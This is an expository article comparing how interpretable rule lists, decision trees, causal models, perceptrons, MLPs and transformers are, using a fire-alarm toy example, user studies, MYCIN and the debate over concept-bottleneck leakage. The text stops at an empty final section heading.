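# Interpretability of neural networks and transformers compared with rule-based, causal and modular models

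## The kinds of model compared, and one small example in each form

In machine learning, a model is a function, usually learned from data, that turns inputs into predictions. Its interpretability is the degree to which people understand it. People have long considered short lists of rules, decision trees and linear formulas interpretable and neural networks opaque, and many also consider causal diagrams interpretable. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call such claims folklore, widely believed but not based on a principled notion of interpretability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already questioned whether linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, and found that authors often call a model interpretable without saying in what sense.

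Testing the ranking requires definitions of the model types and a task small enough to write out as each type. The example used here is a fire alarm with three inputs, each 0 or 1, for smoke, heat and test mode. The alarm sounds if there is smoke or heat and test mode is off, which is the case for three of the eight possible input combinations.

### Rules, causes and parts

A model class is a family of models that share a form. Rule-based models consist of if-then rules, arranged as a rule list or as a decision tree. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) defines a rule list, following work by Rivest in 1987, as an ordered series of rules with a default at the end. The first rule whose condition holds gives the output, and the default covers whatever is left. One list in that paper predicts whether a person's income is high. Capital gains of 5,119 or more give "high", then being single gives "low",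 and three more rules and a default follow. The order does some of the work, since a single person with large capital gains comes out as "high". The alarm needs three rules and a default:

- if test, silent;
- else if smoke, sound;
- else if heat, sound;
- else silent.

A decision tree asks a question at each branching point, and an input follows the branches that match its answers until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The alarm's tree asks the same three questions in the same order as its rule list, and one branch from each question leads directly to a leaf. Every rule list has this shape. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) describes a list as a one-sided tree and adds that a list can express any tree. *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (2024) says that lists can express more than trees of comparable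 size. The two statements are compatible because the second depends on how size is measured. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* measures a tree by its depth and a list by the number of conditions in its longest rule. By that measure the alarm's list has size 1 and its tree has size 3, although a person would find them about equally easy to follow.

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values the equations supply. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the exogenous values settle all the others. For the alarm, with burnt toast and a hot oven as rival causes, the equations could be:

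- smoke := fire or toast
- heat := fire or oven
- alarm := (smoke or heat) and not test

*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) explains that the sign ":=" has a direction, meaning that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and is not merely correlated with it. This direction gives meaning to an intervention, which replaces a variable's equation with a constant and lets everything downstream respond. Suppose there is a fire and somebody fans the smoke away from the detector. The first equation becomes smoke := 0, but the fire keeps burning, heat keeps its value, and the alarm still sounds.

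Only the third equation describes the device. The other two are claims about the kitchen, and the rule list contains no such claims. *ML interpretability* (Räz 2024) distinguishes understanding a model from using a model to understand the world. Reading the rule list helps someone understand only the model. Reading the causal model can also help them understand the kitchen if its equations are true, but they can't establish that by reading it.

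A Bayesian network uses the same kind of diagram but specifies only the probabilities of each variable's values, given the values of the variables that point to it. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) describes a structural causal model as a Bayesian network whose arrows have a causal reading and whose probabilities arise from deterministic functions with noise as an input. Without the causal reading, the arrows just describe a joint distribution. A network with an arrow from fire to smoke and one with an arrow from smoke to fire can fit the same records equally well, but only the first correctly predicts the fan's effect.

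A modular model has parts with separate jobs that exchange little information. In a modular alarm, part A takes smoke and heat as inputs and computes D = smoke or heat. Part B takes D and test as inputs and computes D and not test. Only D, a single bit, passes between them, so somebody can check part A without considering the test switch. Either part could be a rule, a circuit board or a small neural network.

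### Perceptrons, MLPs and transformers

The simplest neural model is the perceptron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and fires if the total is zero or above. Weights of 1 for smoke, 1 for heat and −2 for test, with a bias of −0.5, implement the alarm. Smoke alone makes the total 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the alarm sounds. Smoke and heat during a test make it 1 + 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the alarm stays silent.

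A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts further layers of such sums, the hidden layers, between input and output. Each neuron in a hidden layer passes its sum through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, written relu(x), which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. An MLP for the alarm can go in two steps:

- D = relu(smoke + heat) − relu(smoke + heat − 1)
- output = relu(D − test)

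If neither detector is on, D is 0. If one is on, D is 1 − 0 = 1, and if both are on, D is 2 − 1 = 1. So D is "smoke or heat", exactly as in the modular model, and the output is 1 only when D is 1 and test is 0. The alarm does not need a hidden layer, as the perceptron shows, but the MLP is still a useful example because larger networks hold their intermediate results in hidden layers.

D has a meaning here because a person chose the weights. In training, a learning procedure instead adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. As Smolensky pointed out early on in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, these examples specify only inputs and outputs, not what values the hidden units should have. An unstructured network is one trained this way, without a person dividing it into parts with assigned meanings.

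Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, split their input into a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and hold a list of numbers (a vector) for each position in the sequence. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two stages. In the first stage, several attention heads work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights that add up to 1 across the positions and takes the weighted average of information from them. In the second stage, an MLP processes each position separately. Each stage adds its results to the existing vectors, and this running total is called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as the initial vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added. They call the architecture modular because of this additive structure, and think this makes it easier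 to analyse. But nobody assigned the heads their functions, so ordinary transformers belong with the unstructured networks.

A transformer version of the alarm could have four tokens: one each for the smoke detector, the heat detector and the test switch, and a blank one at the end where the answer appears. The initial vectors mark "a detector is on" in one coordinate and "test is on" in another. At the blank position, a head in the first layer gives each token a weight of one quarter. The resulting average is 0, 1/4 or 1/2 in the detector coordinate and 0 or 1/4 in the test coordinate. The first layer's MLP multiplies the detector average by four, computes D from it as above, and adds D to the residual stream. In the second layer, attention adds nothing, and the MLP computes relu(D − test), where test is four times the test average.

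*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short human-written programs into transformer weights. Steps that treat each position separately become MLPs, and steps that select some positions and average over them become attention heads. The main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled model keeps 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold the program's variables, which are whether the token is an x and the running fraction. Two of the model's four layers do nothing and are there only because the architecture has to alternate between attention and MLPs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also works with transformers compiled from such programs. A transformer can evidently be as legible as a rule list when somebody writes the program first and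 keeps the labels. The transformers people use learn their weights from data, so they come without a program or labels.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

We can try to understand any of these alarms in two ways. We can read the model itself, by following its rules, equations or weights, or we can compute an explanation of it after training, called a post-hoc explanation. Lipton sorted the literature by a similar pair of questions, how a model works and what else we can learn from it, and warned that the division is not absolute.

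Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanation of opaque models in courts and hospitals perpetuates bad practice, and that people should use models they can read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a reason. A common kind of post-hoc explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the opaque one. The surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the original. When the surrogate gives a strange answer, its user can't easily tell whether the surrogate or the original model is at fault.

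The argument is strong against surrogates, but post-hoc explanation includes other methods too. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) also counts the tools of mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc, because researchers apply them after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations, so under Lipton's questions it addresses how the model works. An explanation made after training can therefore still be about the model's internal workings, and Rudin's worry applies mainly to explanations that imitate outputs. *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter, also distinguishes model-agnostic post-hoc methods, which apply to any class of model, from those specific to one class, such as the analysis of what a neural network's internal units have learned.

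A local explanation covers a single output, and a global one covers the whole model. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey on language models, gives physicians as an example of people who must rely on local explanations, while scientists mostly want global ones. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both terms exactly for surrogates. A surrogate explains a model locally at an input if it is simple and makes few errors on all inputs within a chosen distance of that input. It explains the model globally if the same holds over all inputs that matter for the task.

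For the case where the alarm has smoke, no heat and no test, four cases are nearby, counting the case itself, if "nearby" means that at most one input differs. The rule "sound if smoke and not test" gets all four right, so it is a perfect local explanation. As a description of the whole alarm, it fails in one of the eight cases, when there is heat but no smoke and no test, because it leaves out heat.

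How much can be inferred about a model's global behavior from its local behavior depends on the class of model. Räz points out that a linear formula behaves the same way everywhere, so in the perceptron, smoke adds 1 to the total whatever the other inputs are. In a tree, behavior in one region can't be used to infer behavior in the others. The local and global forms of a question can also differ in how hard they are to compute, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) classifies models by which is harder.

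### The same network with its contents mixed

The MLP above passes two numbers to its last step, D and test. A small change of weights makes it store two mixtures of them instead:

- u = (D + test)/√2
- v = (D − test)/√2

This describes the same points with the axes turned by 45 degrees and one of them flipped. No information is lost, since D = (u + v)/√2. The last step computes relu(D − test), which is now relu(√2 · v). The output neuron therefore gives v a weight of √2 and u a weight of 0, and the alarm sounds in the same cases as before.

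| D (smoke or heat) | test | u | v | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron stands for "smoke or heat" any more, because D may be 1 or 0 when u is 0.71, and likewise when v is 0. Both neurons still mean something, since u goes up with the number of conditions that hold and v is positive exactly when the alarm sounds. A neuron one layer earlier still counts the detectors that are on, but no single neuron represents the yes-or-no value, as one did in the first version.

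*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar toy example. Its network computes "p and q" from two hidden values, which are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds the hidden values, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive, which gives the right answer in all four cases. If the first hidden neuron stood for p, then copying its value from a run where p and q are both true into a run where only q is true should change the answer to "true". But the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The same kind of swap works if one first rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees. The paper uses such swaps in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a simple causal model.

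Some parts of a network restrict this kind of mixing. Barez and colleagues explain that a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons of an MLP's hidden layer special. In the alarm example, v is sometimes negative and a ReLU would set it to zero, so the layer that stores u and v cannot use one. The residual stream of a transformer has no operation that singles out individual coordinates, so nothing there makes training favor D and test over u and v. Trained networks may also represent more properties of the input than they have neurons, which is called superposition.

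The rule list and the mixed network give the same output on all eight inputs, so any difference in interpretability can't come from their outputs. This raises the questions of how the model classes differ, given that a person can write the same function in any of them, and which methods of explanation carry over from one class to another. The smallest input change that would silence the alarm is the same for every version because it depends only on the function, but an explanation that refers to D has to be rebuilt for the mixed network.

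## When a person can follow a rule-based model

People who call rules easier to understand than networks may mean different things, and Lipton distinguished three. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure rather than the finished model. For example, we can prove that training a linear model arrives at a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

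A model can have one of these properties and lack another. If the fire alarm manufacturer's rule list labels the inputs x1, x2 and x3 instead of smoke, heat and test, the list is still simulatable because anyone can work out the output, but it is not decomposable because no rule has an intuitive meaning. An alarm for a very large building might have 10,000 rules, one for each room, with exceptions for kitchens and workshops. That list is decomposable because each rule is plain, but nobody could work through all of it in a reasonable time, so it is not simulatable. Understanding a model also doesn't necessarily reveal how it was produced. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of model types, includes a method called GOSDT that produces provably minimal trees. GOSDT and a quick heuristic without any guarantee could both produce the alarm's three-question tree, and a reader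 couldn't tell from the tree which method was used.

Later papers have changed these definitions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines them so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The list with x1, x2 and x3 is a counterexample, unless "simulatable" already includes knowing what the inputs stand for. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* apply algorithmic transparency to the steps from input to output, not to training. A neural network with known weights would then seem to qualify too, since anyone can inspect its arithmetic. Lipton's version is therefore more useful for comparing model classes.

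### Size and form

Lipton acknowledged that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thought that people's estimates of it could differ only by a few orders of magnitude. A big enough model of any class therefore takes longer than anyone would call reasonable. He doubted the usual ranking because a long rule list, a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact network. A linear formula with 5,000 terms takes 5,000 multiplications and about as many additions, while the MLP version of the alarm takes seven operations.

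A large model can also need little work to produce one output. Somebody who reads the 10,000-room list in order may have to check thousands of conditions to find the right rule. But a decision tree that asks about the wing, the floor and so on can single out any of the rooms in 14 yes-or-no questions, because 14 such questions distinguish 16,384 cases. For this reason, Lipton suggested that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single output. A large tree can be easy to simulate in the second sense but hard in the first. In a linear formula or an MLP, the work for one output grows with the size of the model, because every input normally passes through all of the weights.

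People find different small models clear for different reasons. Räz argues that we grasp a linear formula through its form, a sum of separate contributions, and a tree through the way it divides up the possible inputs. The perceptron's weights show directly that test mode cancels smoke and heat combined. The alarm's tree puts the four cases with test mode on into one region, two cases with smoke into another, and each of the remaining two cases into its own. For continuous inputs, only constant functions can be written both as a linear formula and as a tree.

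Räz also looks at multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that mixes the two and builds its predictions from pieces that are flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other. The criterion for choosing a MARS model must penalise two kinds of complexity, one from each family, and there is no theory of how to weigh them. Räz concludes that interpretability falls with the number of inputs, the size of the model, the irregularity of each input's effect and the complexity of interactions between inputs, but that these four factors do not combine into a single score. A small tree can contain interactions among several inputs and still be easy to read, because the interactions take the simple form of one question after another. Räz restricts his claim about trees to small ones because a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite set of data. He rates deep networks as hard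 to interpret on all four factors.

The size of a rule-based model depends partly on whether its rules can use intermediate results. *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Fürnkranz, gives the example of parity, which is whether an even number of inputs are 1. If every rule must refer directly to the inputs, parity for n inputs needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules with n conditions each, or 512 rules for ten inputs. If the rules can define "even so far" and update it one input at a time, two rules per input are enough, or about 20. But the longer version can be better for explaining one output, because a person needs only the single rule that applies, with its ten conditions. In the shorter version, they must first understand all the intermediate results.

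### Counting operations and testing people

One way to compare models of different classes is to count the operations a person must perform. For the alarm, the rule list takes one to three checks, the perceptron five operations and the MLP seven, not counting multiplications by 1. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether such a count predicts how well people do. They counted about three operations per branching point in a tree, so a path of depth 5 took 17 operations and one of depth 10 took 32.

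The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who said they had tried fully and who solved a simple addition problem. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability. The training data were artificial, with two, three or five inputs, so participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. They first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for a given input, then gave the output for a slightly changed input. For the second task, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Guessing would give the right answer half the time on either task.

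| Model | Right on the given input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

As most people would have expected, participants did best with trees, then logistic regression, then networks. For the changed input, they did no better with networks than they would have by guessing. But the drop from trees to logistic regression was larger than the drop from logistic regression to networks, which was not statistically significant on the first task. If "interpretable" means that people can work out the output by hand, these results suggest that logistic regression belongs with networks as much as with trees. Part of the trees' lead may come from their presentation, since participants saw trees as diagrams and the other two models as worksheets full of multiplications.

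The operation count was only a moderately good general measure. Participants took longer when a model had more operations, and some needed over 30 minutes for a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. But they tested no trees or regressions that large, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or to something about networks.

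The second task is close to the one *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used to measure decomposability. That paper's survey measured simulatability by asking people for a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the output behaves when one variable moves within an interval. Slack and colleagues found hardly any difference between their two tasks for trees. For networks, people did worse at predicting the effect of a change, even when they could see all the intermediate numbers.

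Other experiments tested only rule-based models, varying their size. Slack and colleagues report that Lage and others ran six studies, with 150 people each, on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. People took longer with more complicated sets, but the researchers found no significant link between complexity and accuracy. An earlier study by Huysmans and others did find that people gave more wrong answers with larger models, as well as taking longer and feeling less confident. The evidence that larger models slow people down is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause more errors. Researchers often limit a model's size instead of testing whether people can follow it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, restricts the depth of its standard trees to ensure simulatability.

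### Following a model without noticing its mistakes

A person who can work out a model's output might still not make better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear regression. The regression used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. The researchers chose the apartments so that, with one exception, all versions gave the same rounded prediction, which meant that any difference between the groups had to come from the presentation.

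The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the eight-input model were worst, below even people who saw no weights. With eight terms, seeing the formula apparently made guessing harder, at least for laypeople who had to estimate the result without working through a prepared sheet. Participants followed the clear two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input model, although most would have done better by accepting the prediction.

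The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and typical American prices gave the same result.

In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The effect of the warning is consistent with this, but the experiments did not measure attention directly.

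The models in these experiments were linear formulas, not rules, and the users were not experts, so the result may not carry over to a doctor with a short rule list. Transparency did have its expected benefit for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who could design the misleading apartment because they had read the weights and seen that the model would overvalue bathrooms. The participants only used the model on one case after another, which is a different task from reading it to look for weaknesses.

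People's approval of a model is also a poor guide to whether they understand it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when applying it, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. One of their examples is a rule that a city has a high quality of living if it has at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Anyone with the figures can apply this rule, but people gave it a low rating.

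To test the usual assumption that shorter rules are better, the researchers made 158 pairs of a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of cases. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of living, films and poisonous mushrooms. One learned rule classifies mushrooms as poisonous based only on a foul smell, and it covers 2,160 mushrooms in the data. A rule from a different learning method covers 2,192 with five conditions on the veil, gills, bruises, ring and stalk.

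Across five experiments, 390 people gave 2,958 judgments on which rule of a pair was more plausible or on related questions. Rule length made no difference to plausibility in two of the four domains, and in the other two people found longer rules somewhat more plausible.

This doesn't show that people understand longer rules better. The researchers deliberately picked subjects on which the participants could not reliably judge whether a rule was true. The researchers link the preference to a common error in judging probabilities. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about an outspoken woman concerned about social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Adding a condition can make a description sound more fitting, even though it can never make it more probable. A long rule may convince its readers in the same way.

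### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

Decades before these experiments, doctors and programmers worked with large rule-based models written by hand. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. When it prompted the user for information, the user could ask why, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. The user could also ask how it had reached a conclusion, and it listed the rules it had used. These explanations were faithful in a way that a surrogate's are not, because they showed the rules that had produced the output.

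William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that they were not enough. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) discusses a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. A student can apply the rule perfectly without knowing the reason, but a doctor who knows it can also judge when to break the rule, for instance if a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work.

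The order of the conditions could also hide a purpose. One of MYCIN's rules for meningitis checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition is there mainly to stop the program from asking whether a small child drinks, but it looks to a reader like any other medical criterion in the rule. Clancey found that the rules mixed medical facts with a strategy for asking questions, and that this strategy was never stated explicitly. He and his colleagues stated it separately in a later system, NEOMYCIN.

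The fire alarm's rules have the same gap. The first rule keeps the alarm silent in test mode, so a reader can work out that it will stay silent if a real fire breaks out during a test. A reader can't tell from the list whether the designer accepted this risk or overlooked it. The model meets all of Lipton's conditions for being simulatable and decomposable, but the reader still lacks the information needed to decide whether the rule should change.

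Rule-based systems can also become harder to follow as they grow. Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule-based program called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was becoming more and more difficult. A programmer could still read any single rule, but couldn't tell from it alone what it would do, because that depends on which other rules apply and in what order.

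How large a rule-based model can be before a person can no longer follow it depends on what that person wants to do with it. Someone checking one decision needs only the conditions that led to it, some of which may be redundant, and can find them even in a very large tree if its paths are short. Someone predicting the effect of changing a rule may need to know the rest of the model, and XCON's maintainers found this hard with 6,200 rules. The experiments do not establish how many rules it takes for this to become hard. Whatever the model's size, the reasons for its rules are missing unless someone writes them down separately.

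## Whether labels make a model interpretable

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that much of the apparent advantage of rules and causal diagrams over neural networks comes from the words used to label their parts. For example, a doctor understands a rule about alcoholism because she knows what "alcoholism" means.

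### Wentworth's argument

His example is a causal diagram like those of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory behind them. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The argument has four steps:

- The diagram looks clear because its variables have names like "season", "rain" and "sprinkler".
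- The mathematics does not use these names. The same equations could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
- Interpreting a model means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
- Without the names, finding out what a variable corresponds to is the same problem as finding out what a neuron corresponds to, and we are no better at solving it.

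Wentworth concludes that causal, logical and probabilistic models are no more interpretable than neural networks. He adds that labels can do harm, because people who see a variable named "sprinkler" may think they know what it represents, whereas it is obvious to them that they don't know what an unlabelled neuron represents.

The fire alarm's rule list can go through the same treatment. With random strings instead of names, it becomes:

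- if qv7, output 0;
- else if k3m, output 1;
- else if zt9, output 1;
- else output 0.

A reader can still work out every output, as they could when the inputs were called x1, x2 and x3. They can also see that qv7 overrides the other two inputs, and that k3m and zt9 are interchangeable. But they can't tell that the list is for a fire alarm, because the same list could control an automatic door that stays shut when locked and otherwise opens for a motion sensor or a button. A reader of the perceptron with unnamed inputs, whose weights are 1, 1 and −2, couldn't tell an alarm from a door either.

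Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Stevan Harnad, who introduced the symbol grounding problem, writes in *Vector Grounding?* that symbols have arbitrary shapes and that one can carry out an algorithm on them without knowing what they mean. He was responding to a paper that contrasts older symbolic systems with language models, which compute over vectors, and he answers that the symbols of vector algebra are symbols too. If he is right, switching from rules to network weights neither creates nor solves the grounding problem.

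Labels can still carry a lot of information, even though the calculation doesn't use them. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read, and a short text in both Linear A and English. The encyclopaedia contains far more information than the short text but is nearly useless without it. A model's labels are like the short text, and wrong labels would be like a wrong translation. Without the labels, people lose most of what they could have learned about the world from the model, although its outputs stay the same.

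### Replies about size, grounding and form

Steven Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title too strong. In his example, if a task needs 5 unlabelled parameters in a probabilistic program and 5,000 in a neural network, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is interpretable. Another commenter doubted that flexible probabilistic models normally need fewer parameters than networks, and thought they could be much smaller only if people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model.

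The scrambled alarm example supports Byrnes. If we know that the three strings stand for smoke, heat and test mode, there are only six ways to match them up, and the rules show which string must be test mode. With ten strings and ten names, there are more than three million ways. Size therefore matters even without labels, but this is true of every model class. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) argues that networks are large because of the tasks people give them rather than because of their form, which is a separate question.

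Other commenters disputed what Wentworth meant by "interpretable". Ash Gray distinguished knowing how a model's components produce its output from knowing what the components stand for. Gray thought rules have an advantage over networks in the first respect but are closer to them in the second. Alex Khripin gave the example of a handwritten program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. Khripin considered it interpretable because anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth disagreed because its "tree" variable does not reliably track trees. But Khripin's reader knows that the variable corresponds to green pixels, which answers Wentworth's own question about what the part stands for, so the detector is interpretable even though the variable has the wrong label.

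The commenter DragonGod argued that people who build a decision tree or causal model choose what each variable represents and how to obtain it from the inputs. Nobody does this for the variables that a network learns. Wentworth replied that variables in large human-written programs also drift from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He accepted that the problem is much worse for automatically generated systems of the same size. DragonGod thought this conceded the argument. Wentworth answered that a fair comparison needs models that solve the same problems, and people can't write a logical model by hand that does what deep networks do. Such a model would have to learn its variables too.

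Both are right, but about different models. The alarm's rule list mentions only its inputs, which are wired to two detectors and a switch. Renaming the inputs does not change the wiring, so somebody with the device could still find out what qv7 is. The MLP's inputs are equally well grounded because they come through the same wires. But if the MLP learned its weights from data, somebody has to find out what its hidden neurons represent, whereas the rule list has no hidden variables. Rules learned from data keep this advantage as long as their inputs are meaningful measurements, but not if the alarm works from camera images and "if smoke" depends on a network that has learned to recognise smoke.

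Tan Zhi Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, distinguished readable names from readable structure. A probabilistic program is a model written as code that includes random choices. Researchers can have a computer search for such programs instead of writing them, though they still choose the building blocks. One of Xuan's examples is a system that describes a time series by combining components for trends, repeating patterns and sudden changes. A person can tell from the resulting program whether the series is likely to be periodic, even if the variables have meaningless names.

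Byrnes accepted this for small programs but doubted it would hold for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. Xuan pointed to the Unity game engine and GLEAMviz, an epidemic simulator, as symbolic models that are far more interpretable than learned networks, even if they are too complex for any one person to understand. But people wrote those programs, and Xuan acknowledged that automatic methods were only beginning to reproduce the human ability to write them, so the examples don't show that large learned programs would be readable.

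### Named concepts that carry other information

In a concept bottleneck model, people name some of the network's learned variables in advance. One part of the network predicts these concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and another part predicts the species from their values. During training, people supply the correct concept values as well as the correct species, so the concept units have assigned meanings, unlike ordinary hidden neurons. A user can correct a wrong concept value and see how the prediction changes.

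Even a concept that the network predicts accurately may mean more than its name suggests. Suppose an alarm must sound or stay silent based only on the value of one concept, "smoke or heat". The concept is true in six of the eight combinations of smoke, heat and test mode, but in three of those six the alarm should stay silent because test mode is on. If the value can only be 0 or 1, the alarm can be right in at most five of the eight cases.

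Networks usually produce a score between 0 and 1 instead. The first part could give the concept a score of 0.1 when it is false, 0.9 when it is true with test mode off, and 0.7 when it is true with test mode on. Rounded to 0 or 1, the score is correct in every case. If the second part sounds the alarm only for scores above 0.8, it is also right in all eight cases, because the exact score also contains information about test mode. Researchers call this leakage, and training encourages it because it improves the final predictions.

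*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much we learn about one quantity from another. Task leakage occurs when the score Ĉ for a concept provides more information about the correct output Y than the true value C does, so that I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). If all eight cases of the alarm are equally likely, the true value of "smoke or heat" provides about 0.20 bits about whether the alarm should sound, while the leaky score provides 0.95 bits, the maximum possible. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a score provides more information about another concept than the true values do. If test mode were a concept too, the true value of "smoke or heat" would provide no information about it, but the leaky score would provide 0.75 bits.

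Margeloiu and others, and then Mahinpei and others, showed in 2021 that trained networks leak in this way. In one of Mahinpei's experiments, a network learned to score images of handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Another model had to use only these scores to tell odd digits from even ones among the other eight. Both concepts are false for all eight, so correct scores would not have helped, but the model did better than guessing.

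Checking whether the concept predictions are correct doesn't detect leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises someone as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The paper's test for leakage starts with the concepts whose true values are least correlated with the correct output and then adds the others. At each step it compares how well the learned scores and the true values predict the output. The leakage measure is zero if the learned scores never predict the output better than the true values do.

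Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed separate measures for leakage about the output and leakage between concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both to four designs:

| Model | Leakage about the output | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
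| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector, which can hold more information beyond the concept itself, and here it leaked about twice as much as the standard design. The energy-based model predicts the output from the image rather than from its concepts, so leakage wouldn't improve its predictions. A low leakage score, even one as good as this model's, therefore doesn't show that the named concepts explain the output. These numbers also come from a single training run.

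Leakage is difficult to measure because researchers must train another model to estimate how much information a score contains. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found on artificial data that the stability of the estimate depended on the choice of that model. Leakage also varied with the number of inputs and concepts. Leakage estimates from papers with different set-ups are therefore hard to compare.

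One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised way of restricting the information passed on. In the alarm example, rounding removes the leak but reduces the correct answers from eight to five. Adding test mode as another concept would solve the problem without this loss and would let a user see what the decision depends on. This is easy with three inputs, but for photographs of birds it may be impossible to list every property that helps identify the species.

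### More features than neurons

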